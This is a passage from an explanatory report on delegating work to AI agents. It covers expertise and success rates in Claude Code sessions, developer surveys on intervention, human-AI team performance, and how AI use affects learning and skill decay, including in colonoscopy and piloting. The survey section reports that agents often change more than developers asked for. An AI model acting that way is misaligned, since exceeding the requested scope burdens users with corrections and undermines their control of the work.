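The model also rated each person on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice.

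A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes or the person's own confirmation. The figures below compare sessions on similar work.

| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
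| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the gain came from reaching the intermediate level. If that is right, the accountant's firm needs someone with a working knowledge of reconciliation and would gain little from hiring a leading expert.

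The figures for sessions that hit trouble are harder to interpret. By Anthropic's estimate, experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices', so the experts were probably stuck on harder problems. That should have made recovery harder, so the true advantage of expertise may be larger than it looks. But a novice who gets stuck on an easy task may be having an unusually bad session, which would make the advantage look too large.

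Programming experience mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to delegating, or because they may be more likely to tell the agent that it has succeeded, which counts as evidence of success.

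A small experiment also suggests this. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a variant of noughts and crosses, and among those who used an agent, novice programmers' code was as accurate as experts'. The researchers had chosen the task, so nobody needed special knowledge to work out what to build. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

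### Whether the person caused the success

The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings could be correlated even if expertise had no effect on success. When Claude starts well, it has less reason to correct the user, who may then look more expert.

The definitions of expertise and success also overlap. What a person asks Claude to check affects their expertise rating, and passing tests count as evidence of success. Suppose experts and novices both get what they want in 60% of sessions, but experts ask for tests in half of their sessions and novices in a quarter. If tests were the only accepted evidence, experts would reach verified success 30% of the time and novices 15%. That is about the gap Anthropic found, even though both groups in this example did equally well. The overlap can't fully explain the gap, because partial success also rose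 with expertise and doesn't require hard evidence, though it depends even more on the model's judgment.

Experts and novices also bring different work. In typical sessions, Claude took 12 actions per instruction from an expert and 5 per instruction from a novice, or 140% more for the expert. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value and several other things, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only 9% more actions per instruction, or about 41% from bottom to top. Most of the original difference therefore came from things other than expertise. Anthropic adjusted the success rates similarly, but it could only adjust for what it had measured.

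The study could not measure whether anybody used the finished work. It also excluded "headless" runs, in which a user sends a single prompt from the command line, because much of that use is automated. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the company benefits if people in every occupation believe they can use it well.

Researchers could test this better by recruiting 200 accountants and 200 pharmacists and randomly assigning each person to order either a reconciliation tool or a program that checks a pharmacy's stock, all from the same agent. If the accountants get better reconciliation tools and the pharmacists get better stock checkers, their knowledge of their own field must have made the difference, since general ability would help equally with both. People who don't know who ordered each program should judge it by using it for a few months. The researchers could also have half of the participants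 leave after sending the first request, to see how much of the benefit comes from staying involved.

### When developers keep the work or step in

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they sometimes work without one, 59% said doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Better agents should make both reasons less common. But 51% said they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which could still be a reason to work without an agent even if it were perfect.

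After delegating, 57% of respondents watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, is that the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction. Other reasons are that it chooses a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changes more than they asked for (51%). Only about a third intervene because the agent is about to run a risky command. So people mostly step in to get the agent back to what they wanted. One respondent complained, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

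Developers were also less willing to let agents plan than test, with 34% giving them a lot of freedom in planning and 53% in testing. This fits Anthropic's finding that people make most planning decisions. But the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in how much freedom agents got, while differences between developers explained about 28%. If people stayed involved mainly because certain activities required it, the type of activity should explain more of the variation, so some of their involvement may just be habit.

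People who watch an agent don't always check its work properly. Half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These are all self-reports from a sample that isn't meant to represent developers in general. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 responses, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

People intervene often when they work with agents in real sessions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Across all the agents, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes people saved, and people deleted about 30% of it. Developers may delete code for reasons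 other than its quality, such as when they asked for a rough version just to see whether an idea works.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. When it misunderstood something, the person usually had to notice without being asked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions by who wrote the code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines when the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, 0.15 when the person and the agent both wrote code, and 0.12 when the person wrote all of it. People's involvement may make code safer, but developers may also give agents full control over different kinds of program, such as websites, which have more of the weaknesses the scanner looks for.

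Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code also had a higher median computing cost, at $2.71 per hundred saved lines, compared with $0.92 when the agent and a person both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues suggest on this basis that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive. But the figures count lines that people typed, which add no computing cost, and leave out the cost of people's time. If a developer types half of the code, the computing cost per line could halve while the total cost, including the developer's time, goes up.

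### Whether people and AI do better together

None of this evidence compares people working with an agent against the same agent alone, but experiments on other kinds of AI have made that comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly on older AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

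When the person was stronger than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews these findings. When the AI was stronger, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Teams of people and chess programs also did worse than the programs alone once the programs were far enough ahead.

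The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 SD better than people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 SD worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. That would put the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20 SD.

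Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for delegation, which usually divides the work, but it is only a correlation, and researchers may have divided the tasks that were easiest to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that are now outdated.

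The same pattern appears case by case in medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses 8,723 judgements in six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The paper contrasts this with a coding benchmark where an agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. People were much stronger than the agent on this benchmark, so the gain fits the pattern in the 2024 analysis. But current agents complete many difficult coding tasks alone, so a result from an agent that almost always failed is weak evidence about working with agents now.

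*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) is closer to ordinary delegation. In May 2026, 20 experts who were allowed to use agents did better on office tasks than agents working alone, and they did nearly as well on the hard tasks as on the easy ones. No experts were tested without access to agents, so it's unclear whether using agents helped or the experts were already better than the agents. Newer models may also have closed the gap.

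How people take part may matter as much as whether they do. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions with teams whose human members were simulated by software. Adding team members could make results worse when nobody coordinated the work. Results improved when the team shared a memory and one member had to approve certain actions. Real people may behave differently from simulated ones.

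*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of delegated research. AI agents searched for papers, read them, extracted the numbers and combined the results, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. People chose the question, wrote the rules for which papers to include, and set the main analyses in advance. They also corrected the agents while building the system, then checked 30 papers at each of three stages. A model from a different company checked further samples. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the results it examined.

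The researchers did most of their work before the final run, but they gave the agents far more than one request. They acknowledge that their own checks were small and that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

### What one request adds

Someone who writes a single request and leaves still decides that the project should happen and supplies whatever information the request contains. They give up the chance to answer questions, notice misunderstandings and have mistakes corrected.

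*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that answering agents' questions would have raised their success rate by 15 percentage points when a request left the goal unclear. The benefit was much larger when the request left the goal out than when it stated the goal ambiguously. But answers did little to stop agents from breaking constraints, perhaps because an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists, such as the accountant's rule about month-end payments.

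Experts can also notice problems that an agent would not raise. *Position: AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to write up a theorem over eight prompts. The agent planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs. The theorist pointed out missing background, including relevant earlier work, and corrected a false assumption in one step. If the theorist had left after the first prompt, the paper might have been wrong. This is only one case, and much stronger agents now exist.

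A person can do some of this work before leaving the agent to its task. Some developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed had the agent interview them about a task until nothing seemed unclear. Others listed what the agent must not change, or had a second model criticise the plan. One reported that with a tight enough plan, the whole job could run in a single pass. But a developer whom the researchers observed at work said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", and that he saw the gaps only when he reviewed the result.

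The value of a detailed request also depends on how well the agent can guess. Suppose the accountant's request leaves ten choices open, and for each one the agent has a 95% chance of choosing what she would want. The chance that it gets all ten right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If she settles five of them in her request, the agent has only five left to guess, and its chance of getting them all right rises by 17 percentage points to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With an agent that guesses right 99% of the time, settling the same five raises the chance by only 5 points, from 90% to 95%. If she had written just "build a tool to reconcile our accounts", she would have added little that a colleague couldn't have.

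The person giving the instructions still contributes information that only she has. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which some developers handed over a whole task and others split it into steps. The main barrier to using the agent well was that it lacked knowledge the developers had never written down.

Suppose two sister companies are both customers of the accountant's firm, and only she knows which of them pays a certain set of invoices. This isn't recorded anywhere, so even the better agent has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If it has a 99% chance of getting each of the other nine choices right, its chance of building the right tool is about 46%. She could raise that to 91% with one sentence telling the agent which company pays. She wouldn't need to stay involved after that, but she would have to realise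 that the agent needed this information.

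## Whether a person who delegates still learns

The accountant can give the agent information it lacks because she used to reconcile accounts by hand, but a new trainee may never do that. In most experiments so far, people who had AI produce the answer learned less than people who worked it out themselves, while people who asked AI to explain things often learned as much or more. Very few of these experiments involved handing over a whole project.

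### Why doing the work teaches more than reading the answer

People remember something better if they produce it themselves. In a typical experiment, some people see the word "rapid" and the letter "f" and have to come up with "fast", while others read both words. Those who came up with the word are more likely to remember it later. Contractor and Reyes, two economists at Middlebury College, cite research on this from 1978 as a reason to think that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it.

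Mistakes help too, at least when the learner has to fix them. Suppose the trainee matches a customer's £400 payment to the wrong invoice, then finds another £400 payment with nothing left to match it to. To fix this, she has to work out what went wrong, so she learns both the right match and how a wrong one shows up. A finished reconciliation would only have shown her the right match. She would also need to know how mistakes show up to check an agent's work.

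But working harder doesn't always mean learning more. The trainee could spend an afternoon on a hopeless approach and learn less than she would from two minutes with a good example. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, argue that learning depends both on effort and on how much there is to learn from. AI usually reduces effort, but people could still learn more overall if it gives them better examples and explanations than they would otherwise have had.

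### Learning from code that AI wrote

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

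Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The difference is 0.74 SD, so the average developer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. With only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. This fits the idea that people learn from mistakes, because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

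Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers by how they had used AI:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix bugs | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
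| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The four developers who delegated everything to AI finished first but scored poorly. Those who kept asking AI to fix their bugs scored lowest and were also the slowest. Having AI write the code and then asking it questions about the code looks like the best approach, since it took only four and a half minutes longer than delegating, but only two developers did this. The developers also chose their own approach, so those curious enough to ask why a piece of code works might have scored well without AI too.

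The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told them to finish as fast as they could, which may have discouraged them from stopping to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because writing a question to a chat assistant makes people think about the problem.

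*(Im)Paired Programming* compared an agent with a restricted chatbot among 54 computing students building a noughts-and-crosses game. Half used the agent, which edited their files directly. The other half used the chatbot, which had no access to their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements.

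Without looking at their own program, everyone then answered 12 questions about it, such as which functions it contained, what a certain piece of code was for, and what would happen if that piece changed. The students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. One of them said, "I didn't have to think at all."

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, and everyone had only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they started with better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent tended to do worse. The agent's better code had partly made up for their weaker understanding of it. If the accountant only wants a tool that the next person can extend, delegating to an agent might still be worthwhile.

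This experiment is better evidence about understanding than about skill, a distinction the researchers also make. Students who typed a function's name will naturally remember it, but they may be no better at building the next program. The experiment also compared the agent with another kind of AI rather than with working alone.

Careful reviewing didn't fully make up for not writing the code. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes just by sending another request. These groups had only seven and six people. The careful reviewers already knew more about programming, but they still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

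GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far weaker than the models people use now. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for its user to notice and fix, so the user might learn even less. But it can also give better explanations to users who ask.

### Whether experience changes what people learn

David Autor, who co-wrote *Expertise*, worked with six Google employees on a longer trial with people who already had the skill, 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms. The researchers gave two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, a patent-drafting assistant that Google had not yet released (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). Lawyers at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The assistant improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but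 lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

After 90 days the lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI. Those who had been using the assistant did 0.32 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. Three months with AI seems to have improved their reviewing on average, which is encouraging because reviewing is the skill people need most if AI does the drafting.

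The gain went to lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who did 0.45 standard deviations better than similar lawyers who hadn't used AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, even though the assistant had improved their drafts the most. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who used AI had more high scores and more low scores. The researchers think AI may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI narrowed differences in performance while widening differences in skill.

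The reported figures are at least consistent with each other. If 24 of the 91 lawyers who completed the whole trial were juniors who gained nothing, and the other 67 gained 0.45 SD, the average gain would be:

(67 / 91) × 0.45 ≈ 0.33 SD

But the result for juniors is much less certain than it sounds. Only 24 of them did the review without AI, 17 who had worked with the assistant and 7 who had not, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. With groups this small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 SD in either direction, so the juniors' true gain could easily have been as large as the seniors', or they could have lost skill. It is also hard to establish from 17 people that scores split into good and bad.

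Almost a third of the lawyers didn't complete the trial, which could have skewed the results if, for example, those who disliked the assistant were more likely to drop out. Google built the assistant, paid for the study and has the participating firms draft its patents, so it has an interest in good results. But Google wouldn't have wanted the finding about juniors.

Seniors may plausibly learn more than juniors when they delegate. A lawyer who has written hundreds of patent applications can compare the assistant's wording with what she would have written, and notice when it is better. A junior may have nothing to compare it with. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users scored lower at every level of experience, including developers who had been programming for seven years or more. The library was new to all of them, so perhaps experience helps only when it is in the particular subject.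 If so, an expert accountant who has an agent write Python would be in the same position as the junior lawyer.

Autor's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims, along with training in how to use it well. The lawyers weren't delegating whole projects, and working on a draft with such a tool gives a lawyer many more chances to learn than receiving a finished application would.

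### Years of practice with AI

Even three months is short compared with the years it takes to become good at something. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relies on possible signs of it in users' practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick fixes.

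After the release of ChatGPT, users whose traces of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. This small difference may understate the harm. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so people who relied on AI while practicing may also have used it in contests to raise their ratings.

Yao found no clear link among users who had reached one of two elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had started recently and reached the university-level contest, those whose practice shifted most towards the AI pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this could be chance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that programmers get through the qualifying rounds if they use AI to support their practice, but not if they use it to replace their practice. Another explanation is that programmers who improve quickly start solving more problems at the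 first attempt, whether or not they use AI. People who choose easier problems could also show a similar pattern, and would probably learn less.

A larger study, by David Strömberg and colleagues, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the results, students' homework scores rose after they started using AI, but their scores fell in exams without it, including later entrance exams. aiX Weekly's *AI in Higher Education* (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that about 80% of the decline came from students who used AI to finish homework accurately but quickly, though the newsletter's editor advises checking that figure before relying on it. The students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. Still, the results are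 discouraging, because these students came closer to long-term delegation than anyone in the short experiments.

### When people learn more with AI

In experiments by Lira and colleagues, people learned more about one kind of writing when they used AI. In the researchers' US survey, however, 62% of adults aged 18 to 28 agreed that AI makes people learn less.

Researchers taught adults five principles of clear professional writing, then had them practise by rewriting a bad cover letter. Some had an AI tool that rewrote the letter according to the principles. Afterwards, as a test, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI. In an experiment with 2,238 people, those who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who had practised alone, but their test letters were better by 0.38 SD. They were still ahead the next day. In another experiment, people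 who practised with AI did slightly better than people who received feedback from professional editors.

A further experiment suggests why. People who could only read a letter that AI had rewritten, not edit it, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Most of what makes a cover letter good, such as short sentences and a clear layout, is visible on the page, so people can copy it in their next letter.

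People who practised alone, however, wrote no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. They had practised for only about four minutes and then received one suggested improvement, written by AI. So the experiments show that a good example can beat a few minutes of practising alone, but not that it can replace years of practice.

Lira and colleagues also doubt that the result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how anyone reached it. A finished reconciliation shows how some matches were made but not others. The trainee can learn the month-end rule by reading one that matches a ledger payment of 30 April to a bank entry of 2 May. But when it matches one transfer to four invoices, she can see that they add up, but not how to find the right four among sixty.

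People may also learn from examples at work. Yao describes a study of a call centre where an AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. Some of that improvement probably came from ordinary experience, but the staff could still do the job without the assistant.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved learning and that the benefit was still present a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI and half banned it, with supervisors in the room. Students who could use AI wrote better essays and scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on a test without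 AI straight afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead on another test without AI.

These students mostly used GPT-4o, the same model Shen and Tamkin's developers used. The results may differ partly because the groups had different goals. The students knew they would be tested and that their pay depended on their scores, whereas the developers were trying to finish quickly. The subject may matter too, since someone can learn facts about carbon capture by reading a good explanation, but finding bugs probably takes practice.

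Contractor and Reyes also set the same time limit for everyone, and both groups spent about the same amount of time learning. The group with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. But at work, people usually delegate to save time. If the trainee delegates a reconciliation and spends the afternoon reading about accounting, this experiment gives some reason to expect her to learn a lot. It gives little evidence about how much she will learn if she moves on to an unrelated task.

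The results also differed by how students used AI. Those who mainly asked for explanations still had their advantage a week later. Those who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but had lost that advantage by the second session. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and only about 9% of those users had it write for them. That is roughly seven people, far too few to settle how delegation affects learning.

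### Tools and tests that protect learning

An AI tool can be designed to give less help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to Yao, students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse grades in an exam where nobody had it. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. They also did better in practice, with almost no harm to their exam results.

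The hints mainly prevented a loss, and students who used them did about as well in the exam as students who had no AI. Preventing that loss still matters if people will use AI anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which using AI lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints, though participants chose for themselves which to ask for.

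Hints are harder to provide at work. The teachers knew the answers to the maths problems and could plan hints in advance, but nobody has planned hints for a reconciliation tool that doesn't exist yet. A capable agent could build the tool first, then guide the trainee through rebuilding it. That might teach her well, but the firm would be paying her for days of work on a tool it already had.

People sometimes learn more when an AI tutor gives them the answer. The education nonprofit Khan Academy designed its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to avoid giving direct answers. That would have been a mistake for cover letters, since people learned more from seeing a complete rewritten letter than from struggling on their own. A sensible tutor might give complete examples when they show how to do the work, and hints otherwise.

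*(Im)Paired Programming* suggests changes to agents themselves. In its experiment, 79% of the requests to the agent simply copied the task instructions. Students who put requests in programming terms, such as naming the part of the page where a message should appear, understood more of the resulting code. An agent could therefore ask a user who has pasted in instructions to rewrite them in technical terms first. It could also write shorter programs, which the students understood better. The researchers haven't tested either change.

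Users might not want an agent that teaches. The students recognised that they understood less of the agent's code, but still preferred the agent to the chatbot. One student who tried the chatbot called it "totally useless". So people may already know that delegating reduces their understanding, and still think it is worthwhile. An employer who disagrees could require trainees to use a teaching agent, but the trainees could open an ordinary one in another window.

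Another option is to let people use whatever they like, then test them without AI, because work done with AI is a poor guide to what a person has learned. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI scored higher during practice than they did later on their own. People who didn't ask for AI scored lower during practice than they did later, because they were still improving, so comparing the two groups by their practice scores would have been misleading.

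An upcoming test may also encourage people to use AI in ways that help them learn. Yao cites a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses where the main assessment bans it. Contractor and Reyes's students, who expected tests, mostly asked AI for explanations. But the Chinese students also had important exams ahead without AI, and their scores still fell, perhaps because a test two years away does little to change how students do their homework.

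Tests without AI also need supervision. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment online, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. They got reliable results only after they moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

A firm could do this cheaply. Nordqvist suggests that employees review a prepared example before consulting an AI assistant. The accountant could take an old month's reconciliation, put five mistakes in it, and give the trainee an hour to find them without AI. If the trainee finds one in March and four in September, she is learning. If she still finds only one in September, the firm needs to change how she works, even if her reconciliations look good.

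### What this implies for full delegation

None of these experiments had people write a request, leave an agent to work for hours, and take a test weeks later. The closest cases are the four developers who had AI write all their code and the students who used an agent. Those students sent the agent about six requests on average and had at most 50 minutes, so they saw much more of the work than someone who comes back to a finished program.

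Full delegation removes more of what helps people learn. The person doesn't produce the solution, never sees the errors the agent fixed, and may not read the result. Someone who works this way probably doesn't learn more about programming than the students with the agent did, but the experiments are too small and too short to measure how much less they might learn.

A person who delegates may learn things these experiments didn't test. When the accountant's tool listed the payment of 30 April as missing, she discovered a mistake in her instructions and had to fix it. Programmers learn to program by the same process, and it probably made her better at writing specifications. But it worked only because she checked the result and found out why it was wrong. If she had told the agent to fix the problem and never looked at the cause, she would have been like the developers who kept asking AI to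 fix their bugs.

Delegation also lets people do more projects, so what they learn per hour could rise even if they learn less from each one. Suppose a junior programmer learns eight useful things by spending eight hours building a tool. If she delegates it instead and spends an hour checking the result, she learns two. She could delegate eight tools in the same day and learn 16 things, twice as many as before. But this assumes that the eighth tool teaches her as much as the first. If each one teaches her half as much as the one before, the total is:

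2 + 1 + 0.5 + … ≈ 4

She would then learn only half as much as from building one tool herself. No experiment has measured this, but which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on how varied the projects are and how closely she looks at them.

People may also learn more if they try a problem before using AI than if they use AI first, according to evidence cited by Lira and colleagues. The trainee could reconcile a month's accounts herself, then compare them with the agent's version and work out the reason for every difference. This would take her about a day each month, and the firm would still rely on the agent's reconciliation.

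## Whether existing skills fade

The accountant learned to reconcile accounts long before she had an agent, so for her the worry is that she will forget how. The best evidence about people like her comes from doctors, pilots and accountants who used older, narrower tools than today's agents. Some got worse at working without the tool, but others didn't. Some of the losses may come from paying less attention rather than losing ability.

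### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. One standard way to measure a doctor's skill is to count the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish clinics that started using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months or so before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after,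 a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, and the clinics' caseload grew a lot. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

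The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But age alone can't explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by:

6.0 / (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 29 percentage points

A three-year drop in median age suggests a much smaller shift. The second period also included more men, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Patients from the waiting list could still have differed in ways nobody recorded, and more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination.

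Chance may have exaggerated the fall too. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12 percentage points, while at the two with the lowest starting rates it fell by only about 1 and 4. We would expect this pattern if the top clinic's rate had been high that autumn by luck. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that the season could also have made a difference.

The results with AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. In 20 earlier randomized trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. But in Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had AI. Perhaps they had become less careful even with its help, or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas to find.

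If AI did cause the fall, the more likely reason is that the doctors stopped looking as hard, not that they lacked practice. Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. The doctors in their study had still practised without AI in the second period. They did 47% of their colonoscopies that way, and the number done without AI was only about a fifth lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare to rule out a modest change.

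### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

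| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after AI than before it, but the study doesn't rule out a considerable loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a true rate after AI of about 23%, which would be a fall almost as large as the one in Poland. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

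Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the harm may disappear once people stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a three-year study in which researchers put AI in half of one centre's examination rooms. In 2,356 colonoscopies without AI, adenoma detection did not decline over time. Doctors may have been improving for other reasons, which could have hidden some loss of skill, but the result is still evidence against the idea that using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it.

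The Polish result is therefore a reason for concern, but researchers have not yet confirmed it. It is also weak evidence that doctors lost skill, since they may have found fewer adenomas because they were not trying as hard.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in planes with a computer that follows the route. Only two said they ever turned off both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to move the controls to practise flying without them.

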